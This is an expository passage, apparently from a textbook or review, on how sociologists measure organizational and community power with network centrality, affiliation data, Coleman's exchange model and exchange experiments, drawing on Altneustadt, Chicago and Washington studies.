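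Dependence, in the sociologist Richard Emerson's sense, also falls when an organization can get the same thing elsewhere, so the direction of a flow isn't enough to measure it. Suppose the shelter spends $100,000 a year and gets $20,000 from each of its five donors. Losing one donor costs it a fifth of its budget. A clinic with the same budget has a single donor, who pays $80,000. The clinic has a degree of 1 and looks marginal on the map, but it has more reason to listen to its donor than the shelter has to listen to any one of its five.

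In *Environmental Linkages and Power in Resource-Dependence Relations Between Organizations*, Provan, Beyer and Kruytbosch (1980) studied a United Way, a charity that raises money in a community and divides it among member agencies, together with 46 of those agencies. A map of only the grants is a star with the United Way at its center. The United Way has a degree of 46 and lies between all 1,035 pairs of agencies. Each agency has a degree of 1 and a betweenness of 0, so every measure of centrality gives a famous children's hospital the same score as a new counselling service.

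Yet the United Way depends on donors, and it may not want to cut the budget of an agency they love. Provan and colleagues therefore asked whether an agency's links to other parts of the community that the United Way relied on changed the balance of power between the agency and the United Way. To answer this, a researcher needs data on ties outside the network of grants and has to know which of those ties the funder cares about.

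### Nine neighbourhoods in Chicago

Provan and Galaskiewicz later advised a much larger survey by MDRC, a nonprofit research organization that mostly evaluates social programmes. Greenberg, De La Rosa Aceves and colleagues (2017), in *Network Effectiveness in Neighborhood Collaborations*, mapped organizations in nine Chicago neighbourhoods, none of them high-income. They drew up a list of organizations with local groups and the Local Initiatives Support Corporation, which funds community development. The list contained 393 organizations that these partners considered relevant and influential, including schools, churches, police departments, social service agencies and elected officials. Reputation therefore helped set the boundary, as it had in Altneustadt. More than 80 per cent of the listed organizations in every neighbourhood replied to the 2013 survey.

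At each organization, someone who knew its outside relationships picked its partners from a roster and said how closely they worked together. "Communicating" could mean an occasional phone call, "coordinating" meant that the two consulted each other when planning their work, and "collaborating" meant regular meetings and shared responsibilities or resources. Respondents rated these ties separately for six fields of work, such as education and housing. The survey therefore covered each field separately, as the Towertown survey had covered each resource, but it also measured how close each tie was instead of only whether it existed.

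Some smaller organizations named more partners than seemed credible, and maps based on their answers made them look more prominent than the researchers knew them to be from years of fieldwork. Greenberg and colleagues therefore measured how connected a neighbourhood was by counting the ties that others reported having with each organization. This also let them include city agencies that had not taken part in the survey.

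That measure was density, the share of all possible ties that exist, and it was low everywhere. In Humboldt Park, a neighbourhood on the near northwest side, about 39 of every 1,000 possible collaborations in education existed, and 23 of every 1,000 in public policy and organizing. Density depended much more on the field than on the place, and education networks were denser than housing networks across the city. Larger networks usually have lower density, because the number of possible partners grows faster than anyone's capacity to meet them, but the education networks were denser despite having more members. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a housing project needs a bank, some permits and a builder, and more partners may only complicate the deal, while an after-school programme has to recruit pupils in several schools at once.

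A few brokers dominated the networks in some neighbourhoods more than in others. Greenberg and colleagues measured this with betweenness centralization, which is high when a small number of organizations provide the only route to many others. Networks of all kinds tended to be more hierarchical where elected officials were prominent, often through Chicago's system of ward politics, and less hierarchical where community organizing groups were prominent. MDRC's *Power in Community Networks* contrasts Austin, where very few organizations held most of the influence in public policy, with Little Village, where many groups shared it. "Influence" here means position in the network, so the contrast doesn't establish that Austin's central organizations got their way more often.

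To rank individual organizations, the researchers used betweenness and a measure that didn't appear in Freeman's scheme, eigenvector centrality. It gives an organization credit for how well connected its partners are. Each score $x_i$ satisfies

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the one constant that allows every score in a connected network to be positive. In the row F1–E1–D–E2–F2, D and E1 both have two ties. But both of D's neighbours have two ties themselves, while one of E1's neighbours is F1, who has only one. If D scores 1, the Es score 0.87 and the Fs 0.5. Closeness, which had been so important on the Altneustadt map, was of little use in Chicago because it hardly varied from one organization to the next.

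The two measures could rank the same organization very differently. The Quad Communities Development Corporation, which worked out of the local alderman's office, ranked fifth in its neighbourhood's public policy network on eigenvector centrality and eighteenth on betweenness. It was close to other well-connected political actors, but isolated groups rarely reached them through it. Whether that made it powerful depends on one's view of where power comes from. Mizruchi reports Phillip Bonacich's argument that an actor may gain more from partners on the edge of the network, because those partners have to deal with that actor. Eigenvector centrality gives very little credit for such partners.

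Larger organizations, and those that worked in several fields, tended to be more central on both measures. Older organizations and those with more partners in several fields at once also scored higher on eigenvector centrality. The researchers tested these associations by random permutation because organizations in one network aren't independent of each other. They did not claim that size causes centrality. A big agency can afford staff to attend meetings, but a well-connected agency also hears about grants that can help it grow.

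The study's main question was which kinds of network helped people get things done. Successful partnerships were no more common in denser networks. School and housing projects seemed to benefit from a core of well-connected organizations that also worked with each other, whereas earlier research on public services, including Provan's, had favoured a single coordinating agency. Campaigns to change public policy seemed to benefit from a few well-placed brokers, provided that they brought others in. In Chicago Southwest, the Southwest Organizing Project, a community organizing group, was such a broker and led a broad coalition that pressed officials to act on foreclosed and abandoned homes.

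These findings are less well supported than the maps they come from. The partnerships had no common measure of success, so the researchers judged success from more than 80 interviews held after the survey. They showed the network maps to the people they interviewed, and someone who has just seen their organization drawn as a large dot in the middle may well remember its part in a campaign more favourably. Nine neighbourhoods is also a small number to compare, because each has its own aldermen, history and leading personalities.

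When a survey is taken after a campaign, it is also hard to tell whether an organization's central position helped it win or resulted from winning. The Greater Auburn Gresham Development Corporation spent years trying to get the commuter railway, Metra, to build a station at 79th Street. Metra's director turned the idea down at first. A state senator who supported it then put the corporation in touch with the Illinois Department of Transportation and secured an initial $10 million, and by late 2010 Metra had agreed to build the station. Greenberg and colleagues present this as an example of what a broker can do, and the corporation ranked near the top for betweenness in the relevant fields. But they measured its betweenness in 2013, after the campaign had brought it together with a senator, a well-known priest, two aldermen and a state department, so some of its central position may have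 resulted from winning.

Money could also have shaped the Chicago maps, although the survey asked about working together, not about payments. Over ten years the MacArthur Foundation, which also paid for the study, had given more than $50 million to the Local Initiatives Support Corporation and its neighbourhood partners. The two funders together chose local groups to act as lead agencies, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this increased those groups' power. Some lead agencies were still less influential than other organizations in their neighbourhoods.

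## Records of overlapping memberships

A survey only covers the organizations that answer it, so even MDRC's maps of Chicago had gaps. Researchers don't need survey replies to find people who hold positions in more than one organization, because most organizations keep a list of their officers and directors. If the president of a bank also sits on a hospital's board, the same name appears on both lists, and researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory in an interview.

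### People with several high posts

Robert Perrucci and Marc Pilisuk used office-holding in this way in a small Midwestern city for their 1970 article *Leaders and Ruling Elites*. Bishop (1974) describes the study in *Interorganizational Dimensions of Participation and Power in Community Planning*. Perrucci and Pilisuk listed everyone who held an executive or policy-making post in any local organization, then picked out the 26 people who held such posts in three or more. These "interorganizational leaders" made up 2 per cent of the list, so it must have had roughly 1,300 names. Perrucci and Pilisuk compared them with a matched set of leaders from the other 98 per cent on all their measures of power, and found the interorganizational leaders consistently more powerful.

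The matching matters because a typical person on such a list might be the treasurer of a bowling club. If three bank presidents have better reputations than three treasurers, that may only mean that people have heard of the banks.

Even with good matching, contact alone could explain the result. Someone who sits on three boards meets more people than someone who sits on one, and that can be enough to produce a reputation.

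Perrucci and Pilisuk tested this explanation by looking inside the group of 26. Eleven of these leaders sat on boards with one another, forming a closed network. They held the same number of posts as the other fifteen, so a simple count of posts can't explain why their reputed power was consistently higher. They were also more alike socially. But the groups are small, and the eleven may have sat on more important boards. They may also have belonged to one social set whose members were invited onto the same boards and would have had good reputations anyway.

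Perrucci and Pilisuk concluded that power belongs less to individuals than to the roles they fill in their organizations. They argued that the eleven could draw on far more resources than any other eleven people in the city and, because their network was closed, would probably use those resources on the same side of any issue. The second claim is weaker than the first, because even close contact through a shared post doesn't necessarily make people allies. In Altneustadt, Christian Democrats and Social Democrats sat together on the town council but belonged to rival cliques.

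### The same city twelve years later

Lewis repeated the study twelve years later in a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*. The pool of organizations and leaders had more than doubled. There was still a small group of interorganizational leaders, though many more of them now came from private business. Within it, a smaller group was again extremely close through business, social life and shared values. The people were different from those in the first study, and the organizations they represented had changed somewhat.

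Lewis concluded that the structure had persisted while its members changed. This partly fits the view that power belongs to roles. If influence were firmly attached to particular offices, we would expect the new members to come from the same organizations as the old ones, but some of the organizations were also new.

Chance alone would also produce a small linking group, which makes the survival of one less remarkable. Suppose that 1,300 people hold one high post each, and a lottery distributes another 300 posts among them. About 30 people would then hold three or more posts, slightly more than the 26 whom Perrucci and Pilisuk found. The figure of 300 is invented, and real organizations don't fill their boards by lottery, but a researcher who finds a few people with many posts still has to estimate how many such people chance would produce.

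Zajac (1988), in *Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy*, built a baseline of this kind for competing firms that share a director, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. Many researchers had assumed that firms use such directors to coordinate with or control one another. Zajac also reexamined, firm by firm, data that others had used to identify interlocks within an industry. Firms in the same industry are not necessarily competitors, since they may sell different things and have nothing to coordinate.

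The closeness of the inner group in Lewis's study is better evidence of an elite than the group's existence. Chance alone would not select people who do business together, see each other socially and share the same values. But this closeness may have developed after they joined, since people who spend years on the same boards can become friends and start to agree.

Lewis also found that both personal resources and those that came with a position helped people hold leadership posts. Economic resources were important for general influence in the community, but not for moving to higher levels of leadership. A rich factory owner might therefore have considerable influence without joining the linking group, and a researcher who looked only at shared posts would underestimate it. Some resources were useful for general influence and others for influence on a specific issue, so even a correct ranking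 of leaders may not apply to a particular dispute, such as one over a school.

Lewis found that outside corporations had less local influence than other studies implied when they suggested that such corporations were taking over similar towns. But the leaders who were gaining influence showed some signs that outside control might grow over the next ten years. Lists of local posts are a poor way to detect such control, because executives at a head office in another state don't sit on the hospital's board, and the local plant manager may not stay in town long enough to join it.

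### Turning a list into a network

Membership lists form what network researchers call an affiliation network, which links people to organizations. It contains no direct ties between two people or two organizations, so the researcher has to derive them. For example, the memberships of three people on three boards can be written as a table with a 1 wherever a person has a seat.

| | Bank | Hospital | Chamber of commerce |
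|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burke | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cole | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To find the tie between two organizations, multiply their columns entry by entry and add up the results. For the bank and the hospital this gives 1×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 1, because they share one director, Ames. In general, if $a_{ij}$ is 1 when person $i$ has a seat in organization $j$ and 0 otherwise, the number of people whom organizations $j$ and $k$ share is

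$$b_{jk}=\sum_i a_{ij}\,a_{ik}$$

Each pair of organizations here shares one director, so the network of organizations is a triangle. When $j$ and $k$ are the same organization, the formula gives the size of its board, which is 2 in all three cases. The same calculation on rows instead of columns gives a network of people, tied by the boards they share. Faust (1997), in *Centrality in affiliation networks*, credits both calculations to Ronald Breiger, who published them in 1974, before his work on Altneustadt and Towertown.

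The conversion loses information. Suppose that in another town Dunn sits on all three boards, and each board has one other member, who sits nowhere else. Every board again has two members and every pair of boards again shares one, so the network of organizations is identical to the one above. But Dunn's retirement would cut all three ties, and Dunn hears everything the three boards discuss, while Ames, Burke and Cole each hear the business of only two. Under Perrucci and Pilisuk's rule, Dunn would count as an interorganizational leader, but nobody in the first town would. As Faust points out, many different membership tables can produce the same table of overlaps, so a researcher who keeps only the overlaps can't reconstruct the original.

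### Central people and central organizations

Researchers had nearly always made this conversion before calculating centrality. Faust recommends keeping people and organizations in one network, where every tie connects a person to an organization. Two directors of the same bank are then two steps apart, with the bank between them.

Faust's example has six people and three organizations, numbered 1 to 3. Each pair of organizations shares exactly two people, so in the converted network all three organizations have the same ties and a betweenness of 0. When the people stay in the network, organizations 2 and 3 each score 10.5 and organization 1 scores only 4. The difference arises because organizations 2 and 3 each have a member who belongs to no other organization, and the rest of the network can reach that person only through that organization.

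The people's scores differ too. (The letters here are for convenience.)

| Person | Organizations | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 6.5 | 0.440 |
| Q | 2, 3 | 3 | 0.309 |
| R | 1, 3 | 1.75 | 0.286 |
| S | 1, 2 | 1.75 | 0.286 |
| T | 2 | 0 | 0.154 |
| U | 3 | 0 | 0.154 |

Q, R and S all hold two posts, but Q has higher betweenness because Q links the two larger organizations. The number of posts is therefore only a rough guide to how much a person connects. T and U connect no organizations, so their betweenness is 0, but their eigenvector centrality is above 0 because they belong to a well-connected organization. Faust finds this awkward if centrality is meant to measure linking organizations, but reasonable if it is meant to measure status. A new trustee of the city's most prestigious hospital gains some status even if the hospital is their only board.

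Faust also describes a pattern that researchers noticed in records of social events attended by a group of women in the American South. Some women attended only events that a more prominent woman also attended. The same can happen on boards. P connects all the organizations that S connects, so S's departure would not cut any organization off from another. P's departure wouldn't either, but it would leave each pair of organizations with only one person in common.

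Large boards also distort the results. A charity with 40 trustees will probably share more people with other organizations than one with five, even if nobody chose the trustees for their connections. Some researchers tried to correct for this by dividing each overlap by the square root of the product of the two boards' sizes. According to Faust, Phillip Bonacich showed that this correction does not remove the effect.

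A harder question is whether central people come from central organizations. Perrucci and Lewis, writing together in 1989, treated it as something to find out. In one town, the central leaders might mainly work for the central organizations, while in another the two might have little to do with each other. Bonacich thought that neither kind of centrality could even be defined without the other. In his measure, a person's score $p_i$ depends on the scores $q_j$ of their organizations, and each organization's score depends on those of its members:

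$$p_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}\,q_j,\qquad q_j=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i a_{ij}\,p_i$$

Bonacich's version elegantly captures the idea that a board is important because important people sit on it, but using it assumes much of the answer to Perrucci and Lewis's question of whether leaders get their standing from their organizations. To test that, researchers need to measure the standing of leaders and organizations separately and identify each leader's main organization. A table of 1s and 0s doesn't identify it, because the table records the bank president's job at the bank and his seat on the library committee in the same way.

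### From a shared seat to influence

Records make a study easy to repeat, and they have other advantages over interviews. Nobody can refuse to take part, and the data don't depend on people remembering their contacts correctly, which is a serious problem in surveys. Bishop also values the method because it doesn't disturb the community or rely on informants who may be biased. That holds for how Perrucci and Pilisuk identified their leaders, but their finding that those leaders had more reputed power still relied on people's opinions.

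The main weakness of these records is that they show a possible channel between two organizations but not whether anyone uses it. A bank president on a hospital's board may skip most of its meetings, or attend and keep the bank's business to himself. The records also don't show which organization has influence over the other. The president may have joined the board to watch over a loan, in which case the bank is probably the stronger party, or the hospital may have recruited him in the hope of a donation.

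The inference that people who hold several posts have power has nevertheless become practical advice. Penn State Extension's *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development* describes listing the leaders of a town's civic and voluntary organizations and then looking for people who serve with more than one. According to the guide, these people are likely to hold power because of their ties to positions of authority in many organizations. The approach is sensible for deciding whom to call first.

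Bishop describes a study from 1963 that supports the inference. Linton Freeman, who later clarified the measures of centrality, found that people with a reputation for leadership often took no part in decisions but usually headed organizations that did. When he credited these heads with the participation of all their members, agreement between the reputational and decisional methods doubled, to 65 per cent of the possible maximum. However, under this scoring the head of a large organization also gets credit for whatever its members do, including things the head never asked for.

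Bishop's own results are less encouraging. He surveyed 111 volunteer members of a community planning agency, many of whom represented other organizations, and had committee members rate the value of one another's contributions. If shared memberships carry influence, delegates of powerful organizations should have more influence than delegates of weak ones, but Bishop found little relationship between an organization's power and its delegate's influence. However, an organization's influence on its delegate was the strongest correlate of the delegate's attendance.

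A committee may defer to a big hospital even if its members think little of what the hospital's delegate says, and ratings of contributions would not show this deference. To detect it, a researcher would have to read the minutes and count how often the committee dropped a plan that the hospital disliked.

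## Decided issues as a test of the maps

Researchers can check a map of a town's leaders against disputes the town has already settled. If the people near the middle of the map are the most influential, the side they took should usually have won.

### The sides in Altneustadt and Towertown

Laumann and Pappi sorted community issues into types before selecting some from Altneustadt. In interviews, the town's leaders had given their own opinions on four issues, such as the non-denominational school, and guessed everyone else's. Laumann and Pappi then mapped the cleavages, or divisions between supporters and opponents, first for the leaders and later for the town's organizations.

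In such a drawing, supporters of the new school might appear in blue on the leader map and opponents in red. If the colours are mixed everywhere, the dispute has little to do with who talks to whom. If a single line separates them near the edge, it cuts off a small faction, and integrative centrality predicts that this faction will lose. If the line runs through the middle, it divides the most central leaders from one another, so the principle gives no clear prediction.

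An opinion given in an interview is only a rough record of which side a leader took. A leader may have liked the school but done nothing about it, or may wrongly remember, once it was built, having always supported it. Guesses about other leaders' sides may be biased because people often assume that their friends agree with them. This would make the guessed sides match the network even if the actual sides didn't.

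The researcher also has to decide how to score each side. Suppose 30 of the 46 leaders each have a centrality score of 2, and they oppose the other 16, who each have a score of 3. The larger side has the higher total, 60 to 48, but the smaller side has the higher average, so one of the two measures will match the outcome whichever side wins.

Even if the more central side wins every dispute, a map can mislead about who has influence. In the invented town where A and B lead hostile parties of equal size, the notary G is closer to everyone than anyone else is, so whichever party G joins becomes the more central side. If all eleven people have a vote, G breaks every tie and so decides every dispute. If G has no vote and joins the winners just to be seen with them, the more central side still wins every time, but without G affecting the outcome. Knoke lists participation in policy events and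 the determination of their outcomes as separate topics, and this example shows why they need to be separate.

Four disputes are also a very small sample. If each dispute were a coin toss, the more central side would still win all four in one town out of 16, and at least three in five out of 16. The disputes aren't independent either, since the same leaders in the same two party cliques fought all of them. If a Christian Democratic majority on the council carried every vote, the four outcomes amount to one observation about the size of that majority.

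Towertown got a new hospital despite strong controversy. A hospital board had proposed the building and was in charge of planning it, and informants named this board as influential far more often than the average organization. This fits the idea that reputed influence predicts success. But the informants answered while the project was under way, so the board may have owed its reputation to the dispute it was winning. Galaskiewicz's finding that central organizations in Towertown were more likely to succeed politically is more useful because it is based on many organizations.

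Researchers later compared the information networks of organizations in both towns. The organizations with the strongest reputations for power were especially well connected in Towertown but not in Altneustadt, so the results did not support a general rule. In Altneustadt, the central organizations were those that prepared and monitored decisions. The council and the Christian Democrats, who had the majority and could decide without help, exchanged surprisingly little information, but shared leaders tied them closely to each other and to other important organizations.

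A likely reason is that local government in the United States is divided among cities, counties, school districts and other special districts. An organization that wants something therefore has to find allies, whereas a German council can settle much more by itself. If so, a central position in the information network is valuable where nobody can decide alone, and a researcher has to know how a town's government divides authority before inferring influence from its map.

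### Trading control

Counting sides ignores differences in how much each leader cares about each dispute. A banker who cares a great deal about a factory and hardly at all about a school may support the mayor on the school in return for help with the factory. The sociologist James Coleman modeled such trades in *The Mathematics of Collective Action* (1973), and Peter Marsden and Laumann applied his model to a community elite in 1977.

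In Coleman's model, each actor starts with a share of control over each issue and divides its interest among the issues. $C$ is the table of control, with a row for each actor and a column for each issue. $X$ is the table of interest, with a row for each issue and a column for each actor. Every column in both tables adds up to 1. The power of the actors, $r$, also adds up to 1 and satisfies

$$r=CXr$$

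The equation combines two statements. An issue is valuable if powerful actors are interested in it, and an actor is powerful if it controls valuable issues. ($Xr$ gives the value of the issues, and multiplying it by $C$ gives the power of the actors.)

Take a town with three actors and two issues.

| Actor | Control of factory | Control of school | Interest in factory | Interest in school | Power |
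|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Bank | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Union | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

Power and value are each defined in terms of the other, so we can find both by starting with a guess and repeating the two steps. If all three actors start with power of one third, the factory is worth the average interest in it, 0.6, and the school is worth 0.4. The mayor's power is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.36. The bank gets 0.46 and the union 0.18. Revaluing the issues with these figures raises the factory to 0.67, because the bank now counts for more and cares mostly about the factory. After several more rounds, the values settle at 0.69 for the factory and 0.31 for the school.

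The mayor and the bank start with the same total control, 0.8 across the two issues. The bank ends up with much more power because its control is over the issue that matters more to the others, when each one's interest is weighted by their power.

The most powerful actor doesn't win every issue, though. In Coleman's model, actors divide their power among issues in proportion to their interest. The mayor has power of 0.324 and uses half of it on the school, which has a value of 0.311. That gives the mayor 52 per cent of the control over the school, while the bank has 17 per cent and the union 31 per cent. If the mayor wants the school and the other two don't, and the side with more control wins, the mayor wins. Comparing the two sides' total power would have predicted the opposite, since the bank and the union together have twice as much as the mayor.

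So the model can explain why a powerful actor loses, which a map of contacts can't. But it needs numbers that no document records, such as a bank's 0.7 share of control over a factory decision, and the result is sensitive to them. If the bank's share is really 0.5 and the mayor's is 0.4, the mayor's power rises to 0.48 and the bank's falls to 0.35, which reverses their ranking. Estimating control from reputations also brings the leaders' opinions of one another back into the test.

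Interests are just as hard to measure. Pappi proposed that they follow from an actor's sector, so that a business leader has the interests of business. He made an exception for bodies such as the council, which collect the interests of others. But the council was the most important actor in Altneustadt, and the researcher would still need to find out what its members wanted. If the researcher infers this from how they voted, the model no longer predicts the vote.

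Another difficulty is that winning a decision, unlike buying a loaf of bread, benefits everyone who wanted the same outcome. If the mayor gets a school built, a union that also wants it can leave the effort to the mayor and spend its influence elsewhere. *A Reconceptualization of the Problem of Collective Decisions* (1977) criticizes exchange theory for explaining how actors come to hold resources without considering how they use them to produce outcomes. It therefore adds resources, and what each event requires, to the actors and events in Coleman's model. A school needs land, money and council votes, for example, and a bank with plenty of money may still be unable to supply the votes.

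### When some actors don't deal with each other

Coleman also assumes an open market in which anyone can trade with anyone. This leaves out the network, so a well-connected mayor and an isolated one have the same power if their control and interests are the same. Marsden later developed a restricted-access version, in which actors can trade only with those they have a tie to.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the bank and the union refuse to deal with each other, but both deal with the mayor. In the open market, the bank controls 34 per cent of what the union wants, the mayor 44 per cent and the union itself 22 per cent. Without the bank, the union must rely on the mayor for two thirds of what it wants and on itself for one third. Making the same adjustment for the bank and solving again gives the following result.

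| Actor | Power in an open market | Power if bank and union don't deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Bank | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Union | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The mayor gains from being the only go-between, as one would expect from integrative centrality. But the bank remains the most powerful actor despite being on the edge of this small network. The union, on the opposite edge, loses almost a third of its power. The bank can withstand the quarrel because it already controls most of what it wants. Position affects an actor's power here, but less than what the actor brings to the trade.

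Pappi planned to use the open market as a null hypothesis for local elites. His alternative hypothesis was that leaders trade influence mainly within the coalitions that appear in the general power structure, such as the two party cliques in Altneustadt. In 1984, he and Peter Kappelhoff returned to the Altneustadt elite and analysed it in terms of dependence and exchange. In this approach, the researcher uses the network ties to decide which trades were possible, rather than comparing a finished map with the results of disputes.

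If the coalitions don't trade with each other, Coleman's equation can rank members within the Christian Democrats and within the Social Democrats, but it can't compare the two groups. Without trade between them, nothing establishes how much one group's control is worth relative to the other's, so any division of power between the groups solves the equation. The council's voting rules then have to determine which coalition wins, and the researcher could have learned those rules without drawing a map.

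Pappi recognized a further problem with testing a lasting structure against particular disputes. When an issue comes up, people from outside the elite also try to influence it. A plan to close a school, for example, brings out parents whom no informant would have named the year before. Pappi expected the existing structure to absorb such newcomers without changing. This may often be true, but a researcher who keeps to the original 46 names can't test it.

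### National networks with an empty centre

National politics offers many more disputes than a small town does, and several researchers applied the network approach there. In *The Organizational State* (1987), Laumann and David Knoke studied organizations active in American energy and health policy and examined how an organization's centrality was related to its reputed influence. Pappi had made the same comparison for individuals in a West German city. This comparison can support integrative centrality as a description of who seems influential, but it does not show whether those organizations got the laws they wanted.

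The principle had some support at the national level. Heinz, in *Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared*, describes how Gwen Moore used early-1970s interviews with American leaders to identify a "central circle" that linked politicians, business, labour unions, the media and universities. Its members could discuss national problems across all these groups, much as the council and administration were supposed to in Altneustadt.

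In 1983 and 1984, Heinz, Laumann and two colleagues interviewed 776 people in Washington who represented private interests in agriculture, energy, health or labour policy. Each respondent marked the people they knew on a list of 72 prominent representatives. The researchers then used smallest space analysis to place two prominent people close together if the same respondents tended to know both. The result, by contrast, was a rough ring with nobody in the middle, which they called a "hollow core". Even Clark Clifford, one of the most famous lawyers in Washington, was off to one side.

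Heinz reports that essentially the same method found people in the middle among Chicago lawyers in 1975 and again in 1995, which suggests that the method did not produce the hole. The middle was still mostly empty when the researchers mapped each policy area separately, so the hole did not appear simply because few people work on both farm subsidies and hospital insurance. In labour policy, union representatives formed one column and management representatives another. Each side's lawyers appeared with their clients, although they might have been expected to appear between the two groups.

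Direct ties among the prominent representatives showed the same division. In energy, 65 to 79 per cent of the possible ties existed within each of three groups, but at most 29 per cent existed between any two groups. In labour, management representatives reported 15 per cent of the possible ties to the union side, and union representatives reported only 5 per cent of those to management.

This is a serious problem for integrative centrality, which is based on the assumption that somebody coordinates the rest. In any network, some node will have the best centrality score, whether or not it coordinates anything. The person nearest the middle of the energy map was an executive of the Edison Electric Institute, an association of power companies. He was between the coal and nuclear lobbyists, probably because power companies use both fuels. A ranking by closeness to the middle would put him first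 in energy policy, although, judging by his position, he had little to do with settling disputes between oil producers and their distributors.

However, an empty centre doesn't prove that power is evenly spread. Oil producers could win every dispute over energy without knowing a single nuclear lobbyist, if they had enough friends in Congress. The Washington study left members of Congress and other government officials out of both its respondents and its list. Government officials made up a majority of Moore's central circle, so the missing people may have been the ones who belonged in the centre.

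A study of criminal justice in Cook County, which includes Chicago, makes this explanation less certain. Of its 211 respondents, 152 were government officials, yet the centre was again empty in a map of the 53 people with the most contacts. Richard M. Daley, then the county's chief prosecutor, was near the police and the crime reporters, while judges were near other judges. The courts, the police and the probation service each had their own region, and no official linked them all. But courts are supposed to be independent of prosecutors, so we would expect a coordinator less here than in a legislature.

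The researchers did find centres when they looked at only one side in politics. Among 54 lawyers who each served at least three conservative or libertarian organizations, six stood in the middle, between business lawyers and religious conservatives. One of the six was Edwin Meese, a former attorney general. Choosing lawyers who served several organizations made the researchers more likely to find people who linked different groups. But a second study, which asked prominent conservative lawyers how often they were in contact, also found a core.

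Integrative centrality may therefore work better inside a coalition than across a whole political system. A conservative lawyer in the middle can help abortion opponents and business groups agree on a judge, but cannot deliver the votes of liberals, who are not on the map. This fits Altneustadt, where the Christian Democrats had a majority and might have needed someone to settle their own disagreements more than someone to negotiate with the Social Democrats.

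The Chicago lawyers also show how people move to the middle of a network. Four liberal lawyers were much closer to the middle in 1995 than in 1975. In the meantime, one had become dean of a law school, another the city's chief counsel and a third the leading partner of a large firm. Heinz explains that such jobs made them more widely known. They held these offices before they became central, so a researcher with only the 1995 map might credit the network with influence that came from the offices.

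### Disputes that never happened

Bachrach and Baratz argued against Dahl that the strongest people can keep an issue off the agenda. This objection applies to all tests based on decided issues, and to Coleman's model, where an issue that never comes up has no row or column.

Leaving out an issue that was never decided can change the result. Suppose the union in the three-actor town also wants a limit on rents, and cares about this as much as about the factory and the school combined. Neither the bank nor the mayor has any interest in rents, but the bank can prevent the council from discussing them. If we include rents as a third issue, the bank's power rises from 0.51 to 0.58, because the bank now controls about two thirds of everything the union wants, up from one third. A researcher who studies only the decisions in the council's minutes would underestimate the bank's power.

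Defenders of the decisional method replied that nobody can study events that didn't happen, since a town fails to do an unlimited number of things every year. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that somebody wanted the missing decision, but not to ignore cases where such evidence exists. In Altneustadt, Laumann and Pappi also surveyed the general population and measured satisfaction with the community. A complaint that many residents shared and no leader took up would be a reasonable place to look for a suppressed issue, although the problem might also have been too expensive to fix.

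Another reply is to compare similar towns. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the issue, even though the company did little openly to stop them. The two cities differed in other ways, but East Chicago at least shows that the issue could have come up in Gary.

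Network researchers have a partial answer, which is to measure ties without reference to any dispute, as Pappi recommended. The map can then include actors who never had to fight one. The Christian Democrats and Altneustadt's council were closely tied through shared leaders, which would have made it easy to drop a proposal before the public heard of it. To show that this happened, a researcher would need to find somebody whose proposal was dropped, or a leader willing to admit dropping one.

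## Laboratory experiments on centrality and power

In a real town, it is hard to tell whether a bank gets its way because of its position among its contacts or because it is a bank. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign people to positions at random, so rich or stubborn people are no more likely than anyone else to end up in the middle of the network. If people in one position consistently do better than the others, their advantage comes from the position.

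In 1983 the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*, an experiment that tested the claim that central actors are powerful. They cited Laumann and Pappi's work on Altneustadt as one source of that claim. In their experiment, participants one step away from the centre did best.

### Power and dependence

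The experimenters based a rival prediction on a theory Emerson had published two decades earlier. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) criticized studies that rank community members by power. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two actors, so calling somebody powerful means little without saying over whom. Suppose the newspaper editor can embarrass the mayor, the mayor can refuse the local builder a permit, and the builder pays for most of the editor's advertising. Each of the three has power over one of the others, so any ranking would get at least one pair wrong.

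Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. This power comes from B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A can supply and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. With $P$ for power and $D$ for dependence, the rule is

$$P_{AB}=D_{BA},\qquad P_{BA}=D_{AB}$$

Two parties that depend equally on each other still have power over each other. If a newspaper and a department store each get half their business from the other, neither has an advantage, but either could get the other to do a great deal.

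The weaker side of an unequal relation has reasons to change it, and Emerson derived four ways of doing so from his definition. A clinic that gets most of its budget from a single donor can give up the programme the donor pays for, or look for other donors. It can also make the donor want something in return, perhaps by putting the donor's name over the door. Or it can agree with the town's other clinics that none of them will offer this honour for less, so that the donor can't get it more cheaply elsewhere.

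### When one deal affects another

Emerson's rule describes a pair. To apply it to a network, we also need to know how using one relation affects another.

If two people want to buy your only car, selling it to one rules out selling it to the other, so your relations with the two buyers are negatively connected. A café that buys cakes from a baker and sells them by the slice has to deal with the baker before it can deal with its customers, so its relations with the baker and the customers are positively connected.

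In *Power and Centrality*, Bonacich (1987) counts communication networks as positively connected, because people can't pass on a message until they have received it. This helps explain why the most central person typically became the leader in the earlier experiments that Bavelas began, where groups solved problems by sending messages along fixed channels. In these groups, a member who talked to one person could still talk to others. According to Mizruchi, Harold Leavitt found in 1951 that the gap in influence between the most and least central members widened as the channels became more hierarchical.

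### Five people and 24 points

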